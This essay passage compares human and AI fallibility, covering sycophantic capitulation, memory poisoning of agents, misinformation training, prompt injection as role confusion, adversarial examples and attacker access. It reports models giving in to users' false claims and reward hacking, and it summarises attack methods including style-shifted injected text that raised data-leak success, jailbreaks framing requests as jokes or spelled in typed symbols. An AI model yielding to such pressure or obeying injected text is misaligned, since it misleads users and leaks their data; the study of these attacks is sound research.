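In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested this on small open models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly when the question was worded in two different ways. A user then contradicted the model up to four times, with growing insistence, until it accepted a particular false answer. The researchers then asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

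| Model | Accepted the falsehood | Then right in the same conversation | Then right in a fresh one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |

The larger Llama model and the DeepSeek model accepted the falsehood about equally often. The DeepSeek model then returned to the right answer every time in the same conversation, rather like a participant who agrees with the experimenter without being persuaded. The Llama model rarely did so until the conversation was no longer in its context.

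Wording could explain part of the Llama result, because the question in the fresh conversation also included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. Dutta and colleagues tested this on 46 cases, using the same final question in both conditions. The Llama model answered 16 correctly with the full conversation in its context and 42 correctly when a neutral exchange replaced it. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested this way showed no reliable difference. Larger models accessed through commercial services did not generally benefit from a fresh conversation either. After accepting a falsehood, they answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases in the same conversation and 75 of 87 in a fresh one.

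Models that failed to recover sometimes hedged or declined to answer instead of giving a false answer. In an earlier run with five models and the full conversation, 68 of 126 answers were right, only 20 repeated the falsehood, and in 36 the model hedged or declined to answer.

Starting a fresh conversation did not always restore the right answer, even though the weights had not changed. Models can produce a fact in response to one wording and miss it in response to another, so a wrong answer in a fresh conversation does not prove that the model has lost the fact. Similarly, failing a memory test does not prove that a witness has lost the memory.

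### When the falsehood is in the notes

A new conversation can still contain information from earlier ones if the system copies saved notes into it. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, put false information into the notes of a question-answering agent and then asked ordinary multiple-choice questions about computing. By their count, 82 of 1,064 answers changed. Nearly all the changes came from two small open models. Phi-3 14B changed between 17.27% and 34.48% of its answers, depending on the subject, while GPT-5.4 mini never changed more than 0.91%. The measure includes every changed answer, even one that went from wrong to right, so it may overstate the harm.

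*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), a study of groups of agents, also tested saved notes, which it described as long-term memory. The researchers named their subject after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. They first asked 13 models multiple-choice questions alone. Then other agents, playing parts such as an expert or a doubter who is eventually persuaded, argued for a wrong answer. The researchers asked each model again immediately afterward, and also in a new conversation that began with a summary of the discussion.

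GPT-5 gave up 31.03% of its correct answers immediately, but only 1.67% in the new conversation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell only from 63.67% to 55.63%, so it mostly kept the false answers.

The 1.67% does not fit the paper's other figures. GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong before any discussion. If it lost only 1.67% of its correct answers, it could have got at most about 19% wrong, yet the paper gives an error rate of 39.33%. Several other models' figures for this condition have the same problem. The figures for a simpler group, whose members had no assigned parts, are consistent and show the same contrast. GPT-5's figure fell from 27.42% to 2.96%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's only from 53.26% to 49.40%.

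Xu and colleagues attribute the general decline to "memory decay", but a stored summary does not fade. A model may have done better because the summary left out the persuasive details, or because the model gave less weight to a summary than to a live discussion. The test also has little to do with remembering events, since its questions include identifying languages, recommending films and closing brackets in the right order.

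Notes can also lose the source of the information they hold, which makes them the closest machine counterpart to a witness's memory. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) adapted Loftus's misinformation design, among others, to test six systems that keep notes. In some episodes, a reliable source corrected an earlier fact, so the system should have updated its notes. In others, the conflicting claim was a rumour or an AI assistant's invention, so the system should have kept the original. Overall scores ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%, and most systems were better at reporting the current fact than its source. If a system's notes record only that the sign said "yield", it cannot later tell from them that this came from a questionnaire.

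### When the falsehood is in the weights

Training on false statements does change a model's weights, so it makes sense to ask whether the original fact survives. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements for each false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

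The researchers also used the models' knowledge indirectly, in a guessing game. A fixed program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a certain group of four. Compared with matching training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of games in which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. One Llama model favoured the false capital 99.4% of the time in the direct comparison, yet the program using its answers picked the true one in 88.4% of games.

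Like the modified test for witnesses, the game suggests that information about the original fact can survive even when the obvious question produces the false answer. The comparison is limited because the game combines several answers and can correct one mistake among them. The game shows that the true capital still influenced the answers, but the model may not have held two complete memories side by side.

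Correcting the weights can be harder than starting a new conversation. Tian and Rizoiu retrained a model on the true capitals until it preferred them in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The damaged model's yes-or-no answers had become nearly useless, but they seldom led the program to the false capital, so the old falsehood was not simply coming back. The result comes from three runs with one model, in which the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers had added the false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected model still scored 82.7%.

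In a further experiment, models made an error that looks more human. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police took legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to how people remember the gist of a story after forgetting its exact figures.

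### Who is speaking?

Prompt injection looks like a failure of source monitoring, because the model treats words from a web page as if they came from its user. The model's context is a single text in which labels mark the user's words, the model's own output, and outside material. Developers want a model to follow the user's instructions and to treat a web page only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker by style more than by label. To test this, they put identical passages inside different labels and trained a simple program, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which label surrounded the passage. Since the words were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

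The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the reasoning was the model's. The figure was 83% with no labels and 85% when they relabelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text apparently mattered more than the label.

The probe also helped to predict which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This could be only a correlation, but in a related set of attacks, changing the style of the inserted text without altering its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

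*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) notes that people, too, can find it harder to identify a source when their own material resembles someone else's. But a witness has no label to consult, whereas when a prompt injection succeeds, the label identifying the source is still in the model's context. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could identify with perfect accuracy the words they had just produced, because the words were still there to look up.

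The comparison with human source monitoring fits a model's weights better, because they hold no reliable record of where a fact came from. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) calls this "source amnesia", a term from psychology, and gives the example of a medical answer that mixes accurate information with fiction.

A witness who confuses sources gives a false report, but a language model that confuses them may also follow instructions planted in the text it reads. A closer human parallel to prompt injection is an employee who obeys a forged message from the boss.

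### Which witness safeguards carry over?

The advice to use neutral wording also applies well to language models. Yang and colleagues advise users to state the question without adding the answer they prefer, much as a careful interviewer asks what the witness saw without suggesting a stop sign. This takes no extra effort and removes the pressure, so the model doesn't have to resist it.

Warnings help models, as they help people, but they don't prevent every error. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers told models to correct any misinformation in questions the models could otherwise answer. The models corrected 48.25% of the misinformation and still followed it 31% of the time. In Dutta and colleagues' 46-case comparison, the final question also included an instruction to disregard earlier claims, but the Llama model still got 30 of the 46 cases wrong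 when given the full conversation.

More detailed instructions can work better. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on an answer from its own knowledge before considering the group's claims. This lowered the share of correct answers it gave up from 56.0% to 17.0%. Telling it to examine the speakers' credibility and motives lowered the share to 25.2%.

Too much suspicion also causes errors. When Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model only to resist false claims, it abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers after other agents gave it the *correct* answer. Training that also included helpful advice reduced this to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

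Source labels have mixed results. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found that models gave less accurate answers when a falsehood came from a supposedly more credible source. Models can therefore take a stated source into account, but a respectable label may make a falsehood more harmful. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that labels alone are a poor defence against text written to sound like someone else. Unlike a witness's memory, a model can be given an external check. The software around it has a record of which words came from a web page and could block certain actions regardless of how the model interprets those words.

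**Recording a witness's confidence early** is similar to recording a model's first answers. Yang and colleagues used a model's answers before the user pushed back to judge whether it could solve a puzzle. This separated cases where the model usually held firm from cases where it often gave in. A model's stated confidence is less reliable, since the models Kalai and colleagues tested kept guessing even when abstaining would have scored better.

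**Limiting repeated questions** matters within one conversation. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although it gave the models no new information. Each interview with a witness may affect the next, but a user can open a new conversation with a model, turn off saved notes, and ask the question neutrally as often as needed. The answers would still all come from the same weights, so ten matching replies are not equivalent to ten witnesses who agree.

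## Is it a double standard to call machines fragile?

It is a double standard to treat a mistake as proof that a machine understands nothing if people who do understand make the same mistake. It is still fair to ask how often a machine fails at a particular job and whether anyone would notice. In "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?", Buckner makes a detailed charge of double standards against claims about what networks are like, not against worries about safety.

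### Buckner's argument

Buckner is answering critics who say that deep networks are fundamentally unlike human minds. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Critics cite faults in deep networks, such as brittleness (failing after a small change to the input), as evidence that networks are fundamentally unlike minds.
2. These faults are evidence of a difference only if people are mostly free of them.
3. The belief that people are free of them comes from introspection and cultural tradition. When researchers examine people as closely as networks, they find many of the same faults.
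4. So the faults do not show that networks are fundamentally unlike minds.

Buckner says he is not trying to prove a deep similarity between networks and minds, and he sets aside several other possible differences, such as whether networks can tell causes from mere correlations. A reader could accept all four steps and still think the two have little in common.

Anthropofabulation, his name for the inflated standard in step 3, began as a criticism of research on animals. It combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform. In some studies, for example, the human participants sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas. Anyone who assumes that human ability doesn't depend on such support is likely to overlook this difference.

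Step 3 needs evidence about people, and Buckner offers some for each criticism he discusses. One criticism is that networks need far too many examples. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on over 100 million games, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Children seem to learn about a new toy from a single encounter. Buckner replies that a single encounter contains many examples. At his figure of 10 to 12 images per second for human vision, ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain may also replay them during sleep, so he puts the total in the tens of thousands. This count is generous because most of the views are nearly identical, but networks do benefit from training on successive frames of video.

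Critics also complain that nobody can tell why a network gives the answer it does. People can explain their choices, but their explanations are not always true. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers ask people to choose between options, distract them, and then hand them something they did not choose. Most people readily justify it as their own choice, often without noticing the switch.

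Critics also fault machines for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. One network playing a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the race. Human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours straight building and dismantling copper statues because this earned them a few experience points each time. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game. The parallel is close, but a critic could answer that the players knew they were exploiting a badly designed game, while the network had no goal other than its score.

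### Could the network be right?

Buckner replies differently on adversarial examples, suggesting that the network's answer may not be a mistake. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. An image classifier has to choose a label from its list, so it cannot indicate that something resembles one thing but is another. When a network labels a golden blob "bagel", it may have correctly detected a resemblance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of the argument, Buckner also says that critics are comparing a machine's quick intuition with a person's considered judgment.

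This defence relies on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can guess a network's labels. Dujmović and colleagues later rescored the data and found much lower agreement, so the defence now looks weaker. It also doesn't fit the panda, which doesn't look like a gibbon to anyone. For such cases Buckner turns to Ilyas and colleagues, who found that perturbations carry information that helps predict the label. He argues that if people miss this information only because their perception is less acute, using it should not count against a network's intelligence, just as Einstein's ability to see what others had missed did not count against his.

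But the same finding also partly supports the critics. Communications of the ACM quotes Ilyas as saying that these features are useful but easy to subvert, and that this underlines "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". Buckner defends the network by arguing that it uses evidence people cannot see. That may rebut the charge that the network is stupid, but it does not show that people have the same weakness, as step 3 requires.

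Buckner later complicated the suggestion that the network may be right. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) proposes that at least some of the features are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch, although the horn does not change. Someone who knows the cause can use the drop to estimate the train's speed, but a naive listener will draw the wrong conclusion. Buckner counts perceptual illusions as artefacts too. Adversarial examples and illusions could therefore both be by-products of processing without sharing a mechanism.

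The preprint of that paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests ways to tell an artefact from a real feature, such as checking whether anything else changes when the suspected artefact is changed. When Buckner lived in Germany, one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a disturbance of vision, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but medication that removed it would not have changed the forest. If the faint patterns in adversarial examples are like this, a network can use them to do well on ordinary photographs and still be wrong about the altered panda.

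### What a test lets a system show

A machine's error on a test may not reveal an underlying fault, whether or not people make the same error. Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows, its competence, from what it does on a particular occasion, its performance. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for the limits on each side's performance.

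An apparent difference between people and machines can disappear when both are tested in equivalent ways. A team led by the vision scientist Shimon Ullman found that people can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy fell gradually, so the team concluded that human recognition is a fundamentally different process. But the team had selected the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply. People and networks still needed different pieces, so they do not rely on all the same details, but the sharp drop was no longer evidence of a fundamental difference.

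Other differences remain even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge simple drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but had trouble learning to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability, because they had the same two answers to choose from as people did, poor eyesight did not explain the failure, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. The study dates from 2018, so it does not show what newer designs can do.

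*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) makes a similar case for language models. It describes an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people got instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no guidance. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

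Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. Another bias they describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a successful method because people do not use it. They say that a model that has memorised a long list of sums cannot add, but one with a general method of addition can, even if its method is nothing like ours.

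They also complain that machine-learning researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to explain away models' successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that this bias might lead researchers to expect near-perfect scores from a model on grammar tests while ignoring people's slips. A consistent researcher would either excuse both the model's slips and people's or count them all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against errors in both directions, since it is also easy to read human qualities into a model's output.

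If researchers could blame any failure on the test, no result would count against a machine. Millière and Rathkopf therefore accept this excuse only if the test makes an extra demand that lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. Their example is a study by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also measured directly which sentence the models assigned a higher probability, and this often gave better results. Following grammar does not require answering questions about it, so the excuse is fair in this case.

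It is harder to say whether the excuse covers adversarial examples. A perturbation certainly lowers performance, but whether resisting it is part of the ability to recognise pandas depends on how that ability is defined. The network has the ability if it means only labelling ordinary photographs correctly, but not if it also includes giving the same answer when nothing visible has changed. Some disputes about double standards are about definitions like this one, and further experiments will not settle them.

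### Are machine errors stranger than ours?

Someone who has to catch mistakes needs to know what kinds to expect, whatever those mistakes reveal about competence. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that many safeguards exist because of mistakes people typically make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that surgeons operate on the correct one. Such safeguards work because human errors are fairly predictable. They tend to occur at the edges of a person's knowledge, in clusters, and more often when the person is tired. Someone who is bad at calculus is also likely to answer a calculus question with "I don't know."

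Schneier and Sanders argue that language models do not follow this pattern. The models' errors are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. It will also sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the errors are less random than this. Kalai and colleagues noted that models are much more reliable on capital cities than on the titles of books and articles. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to users far more often on hard puzzles than on well-established facts, especially when they could not solve the puzzle. These errors do come at the edges of what a model knows or can do. But neither study compared how errors are spread across subjects in models and in people, which a proper test of the claim would require.

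Some machine errors also follow a pattern that nobody would guess from experience with people. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually tell that two lines were unequal in length, but it almost never could when the lines had the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Someone who had seen only the first result would have no reason to expect the second.

The claim about confidence described some models well but has become less true. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never declined to answer a short factual question, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the time. But when Kalai and colleagues penalised wrong answers, they found that models still don't say "I don't know" often enough.

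Schneier and Sanders may also view people too favorably. In the choice-blindness experiments, people readily explained choices they had never made, and in the road-sign experiments, misled witnesses were sometimes surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. People's confidence helps identify their mistakes in some settings, but not in all.

They concede that some machine errors look human. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, as they can in an opinion poll. Models may favour familiar place names, perhaps as people say the first thing that comes to mind, and some models lose track of facts in the middle of long documents. Many of the tricks that get a model to break its developer's rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on people. Others would not, as when one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling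 them out in pictures made of typed symbols.

Strange errors can be easier to catch. Suppose a model and the person checking its work each get 10 answers in 100 wrong. If they get the same questions wrong, the check catches none of the model's errors. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only about one question in 100, so the check can catch about nine of the model's ten errors. This works only if the checker answers each question independently. A person can reject advice to eat rocks at a glance, but can't tell an invented birthday from a real one without looking it up.

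Machines also allow safeguards that people would not put up with. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. Comparing two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, is a simple version of this.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he suspected that AI models hallucinate less than people but "in more surprising ways". According to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, he was arguing that hallucination does not prevent progress towards human-level AI, and he said the comparison depends on how one measures it. Business Today (2025) reports that he defined hallucination as confidently saying something wrong and cited internal tests in which Anthropic's Claude models beat people on factual quizzes.

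Factual quizzes favour a system that has learned from a vast body of text, and they are a poor guide to how often it will misreport a document or invent a source. Internal tests are also hard to judge without knowing who the human participants were and whether they could look things up or decline to answer. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. To apply Amodei's definition, researchers would also have to measure confidence in the same way for people and models. They could ask both to bet on their answers, for instance, since fluent writing is not a measure of confidence.

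Even then, the result could depend on how researchers count errors. Suppose a person answers only 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while a model answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The person has made fewer false statements, but half of the person's answers were false, compared with a third of the model's. Amodei's claim would be true only if researchers compared the share of answers that were false rather than the total number. The share should matter to a user who relies on each answer, while the total should matter to someone worried about how much false information a system spreads.

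Researchers could also test his remark about surprise by asking volunteers which of a set of questions a model would get wrong and which another person would get wrong. If the volunteers predicted the person's errors much better, Amodei, Schneier and Sanders would all be right that machine errors are more surprising. Repeating the test with people who use the model every day would also be worthwhile, because errors that surprise a newcomer may be familiar to them.

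A low error rate in a test can also be misleading if the system used a method that will not work elsewhere. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by whether the picture contained a ruler, which was less likely to appear in photographs of harmless growths. The system might well have compared favourably with a doctor on those photographs, but its score would be a poor predictor of its accuracy in a clinic that used rulers differently.

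### When "people do it too" is a good answer

If a critic claims that anything that makes a certain mistake cannot understand what it is doing, one person who understands and still makes that mistake is enough to refute the claim. It does not matter how often people make the mistake.

The reply works only if people make the same mistake, however. Critics have specific errors in mind, such as calling a clear photograph of a panda a gibbon after a change too small to see, and nobody has shown that people do that. Both people and networks can be fooled by images in a broader sense, which no critic claims is proof of a lack of understanding. The reply also provides no evidence that the machine does understand, just as the fact that people sometimes get the time wrong is no evidence that a stopped clock understands time.

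Amodei gave a version of the reply when, according to Madhyamam Online, he pointed out that errors are common in professions such as politics and the media. This is relevant to whether a system that hallucinates could have human-level intelligence, but it does not help a law firm decide whether to let a model draft its court filings. The firm needs to know how often the model invents precedents and how many of them the firm's checks would miss.

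Buckner says that adversarial examples remain a security threat even if a network's answers are in some sense correct, and that there may be good reasons to demand more from networks than from people.

One such reason is that existing checks may suit human errors better. Suppose a hospital clerk makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 prescriptions, and a pharmacist who knows the usual slips catches 9 of them. A model makes 5 mistakes in the same number of prescriptions, but they are unfamiliar, so the pharmacist catches only 2. One of the clerk's mistakes reaches a patient, compared with three of the model's. If the mistakes are equally harmful, the hospital has good reason to keep the clerk, although the model makes half as many errors. This is not a double standard, because the hospital judges both by how many mistakes reach patients.

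The same standard could favour the model. If the hospital found a check that let through only one of the model's mistakes in every 2,000 prescriptions, the model would be twice as safe as the clerk. Anyone who still rejected it simply because it makes mistakes would be holding it to a standard the clerk does not meet.

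## Does human fallibility show how easily a machine can be attacked?

Average error rates are a good basis for choosing between a clerk and a model only when nobody is trying to make either of them fail, because an attacker looks for the inputs that cause errors. Human fallibility suggests at most that every imperfect system has such inputs. How easily an attacker can find them depends on access, and attackers have far more access to machines than to people.

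### The inevitability argument

The most precise argument that imperfect systems must be foolable comes from geometry. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with errors that involve no attacker. Suppose someone makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and finds that a classifier mislabels 1% of them. If the classifier is linear, this determines how far the original picture is from the nearest error:

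*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here *d* is the size of the smallest change that causes an error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier mislabels. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If μ is 1% and σ is 0.1, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and *d* is 0.23.

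A typical noisy copy is much further from the original than that. Noise alters all *n* numbers in the picture, which puts the copy about σ√*n* away. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so the distance is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The classifier correctly classifies 99% of the copies at that distance, yet the nearest error is more than 20 times closer. This surprising gap appears only when there are many dimensions. In a picture made of only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

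Making the classifier more accurate helps very slowly, as the same formula shows for σ = 0.1:

| Noisy copies mislabelled | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million moves the nearest error only about 2.6 times further away.

Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula was close for most of their test pictures. For example, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

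A second result also applies to nonlinear classifiers. At least half of the *noisy copies* lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the region where the classifier goes wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had already suggested in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that vulnerability results from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Proofs of this kind usually cover simple invented datasets, because they require knowing exactly how the data are distributed. Ford and colleagues avoid that problem by adding noise whose distribution they know.

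The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The noise does not change the correct answer.
- The system makes at least some errors on noisy pictures.
- The system always gives the same answer to the same picture.
- For conclusions about the original picture, the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat nearby.

The last assumption can fail. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained digit classifier that had become better at resisting small changes but not at reading noisy digits.

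The second result could apply to people as well as machines. If a person misread 1% of the noisy copies, half of all the noisy copies would be within 0.23 of a picture that the person would misread. However, the third assumption is doubtful for people, since someone may read a noisy picture correctly now and wrongly a minute later. People also do distinctly better than networks on noisy images, so they may be further from their nearest errors, but the table suggests that even a large advantage in accuracy would not increase that distance very much.

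### An error can exist and still be hard to find

The theorem implies that an error is nearby but doesn't give its direction. Suppose an attacker knows that a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs makes an error at a distance of 0.23, and tries changes of twice that size in random directions. Each attempt has less than one chance in 10¹⁹⁰ of reaching an error. An attacker who can compute the gradient finds the right direction in one step.

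Two systems can therefore have errors at exactly the same distance and differ enormously in how easy they are to attack.

### What access is worth

Someone trying to mislead a witness gets a few conversations, and each one changes the witness. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can copy the model, read all its weights, query it without limit, and reset it after each attempt.

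The number of attempts alone can decide the outcome. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each attempt to fool the witness or the model has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of succeeding. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 0.00001 after ten attempts on the witness, but above 0.9999 after ten million attempts on the model. The two are equally fallible per attempt, but the model faces far more attempts.

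Attempts are not really independent. A witness may become suspicious after a few strange questions or start to remember things differently. A failed attempt on a model takes the attacker almost no time or money, and the attacker can learn from it what to try next, so ten million well-chosen attempts should do better than the formula predicts. An attacker with white-box access can skip most of the guessing.

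Attacks that rarely work can also succeed against people if there are enough attempts. A fraudster who sends one message to each of ten million people, with a one-in-a-million chance of fooling each, will fool ten on average. This supports comparing prompt injection to online scams, but the fraudster can't choose the victims, and the message that fooled them will fail on nearly everyone else. An attacker who makes ten million attempts on one model gets the intended target and can often reuse the successful input.

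Developers can take away some of this access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the weights secret, limit queries and close suspicious accounts. If it stops each attacker after 1,000 attempts, an attacker using the one-in-a-million attack has only a 0.1% chance of success, although one with many accounts gets more attempts. The company can also make the ten million attempts itself before releasing the model, whereas nobody can test a witness that many times before a trial.

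### Steering human choices

People might look more fragile if attackers had the same access to them as to machines. Nobody can copy or reset a person, but researchers can train a neural network to stand in for one. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* to build programs that steer people's choices. Training such a program directly on people would have taken far too many games, so they trained a network to predict how people choose, and then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network. For the simplest game, they compared versions of the adversary trained for 100,000 to 900,000 steps, then tried the best one on people.

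In that game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling face told them when they had earned a reward. The adversary's task was to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary assigned rewards to the other square when it predicted that people would not choose that square, so they rarely saw those rewards.

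In the second game, people had to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about each person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In each of the third game's ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and could give some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the trustee made more than a trustee that gave back random shares. It repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to equalise the players' earnings, reduced the gap between them, so the same method can also make outcomes fairer.

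These effects are real but modest, and not all of them are mistakes. Someone who favours the square that keeps paying is responding sensibly to the rewards they have seen. Each reward was worth about a cent. The adversaries also needed many rounds to have an effect, whereas a single altered picture is enough to fool a classifier.

The attacks were also much stronger when the adversary had learned how people in particular choose. Dezfouli and colleagues tested two adversaries against the network that stood in for people. The adversary trained on that network got it to make the target choice 76.4% of the time, while one trained on a standard learning algorithm succeeded only 58.1% of the time.

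PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a study that compares people and language models without giving the attacker inside knowledge of either. Researchers gave the models a text version of a visual game designed for people, in which players pay to uncover hidden prizes, and varied whether the game suggested, highlighted or preselected an option. According to the headline, the models were far easier to sway. The change from visuals to text could explain part of the difference, but unequal access to inner workings could not, because neither people nor models faced an attack computed from their own.

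### Steering neurons

Electrodes give researchers a limited view inside a living brain. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network model of the visual system to create images that drove chosen neurons in monkeys beyond their natural levels of activity. The neurons were in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. The images were new patterns that did not have to stay close to any photograph.

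Guo and colleagues later set strict limits on how much a photograph could change. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and improved their model of those sites from day to day. With the smallest change they tested, an overall size of 1, the attacks moved the neurons' activity 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. That change is smaller than turning one black pixel white, and people who compared altered and original pictures detected it with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

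Neurons responded strongly to alterations of size 10, a third of the limit in the experiment that changed about 90% of people's answers. At 17 of the sites, altered pictures from the categories that normally drew the weakest response made neurons fire 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from the categories that drew the strongest.

By these measurements, the neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network and slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues had full knowledge of the networks but only an approximate model of the neurons, so the neurons may be more sensitive than measured. These results are the clearest evidence that a brain looks more fragile as the attacker learns more about it.

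Guy Gaziv, who also led the 2023 experiment on people's answers, has since tried to control several neural sites at once. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, worked with three monkeys over two days at a time:

1. On the first day, they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses of about ten sites.
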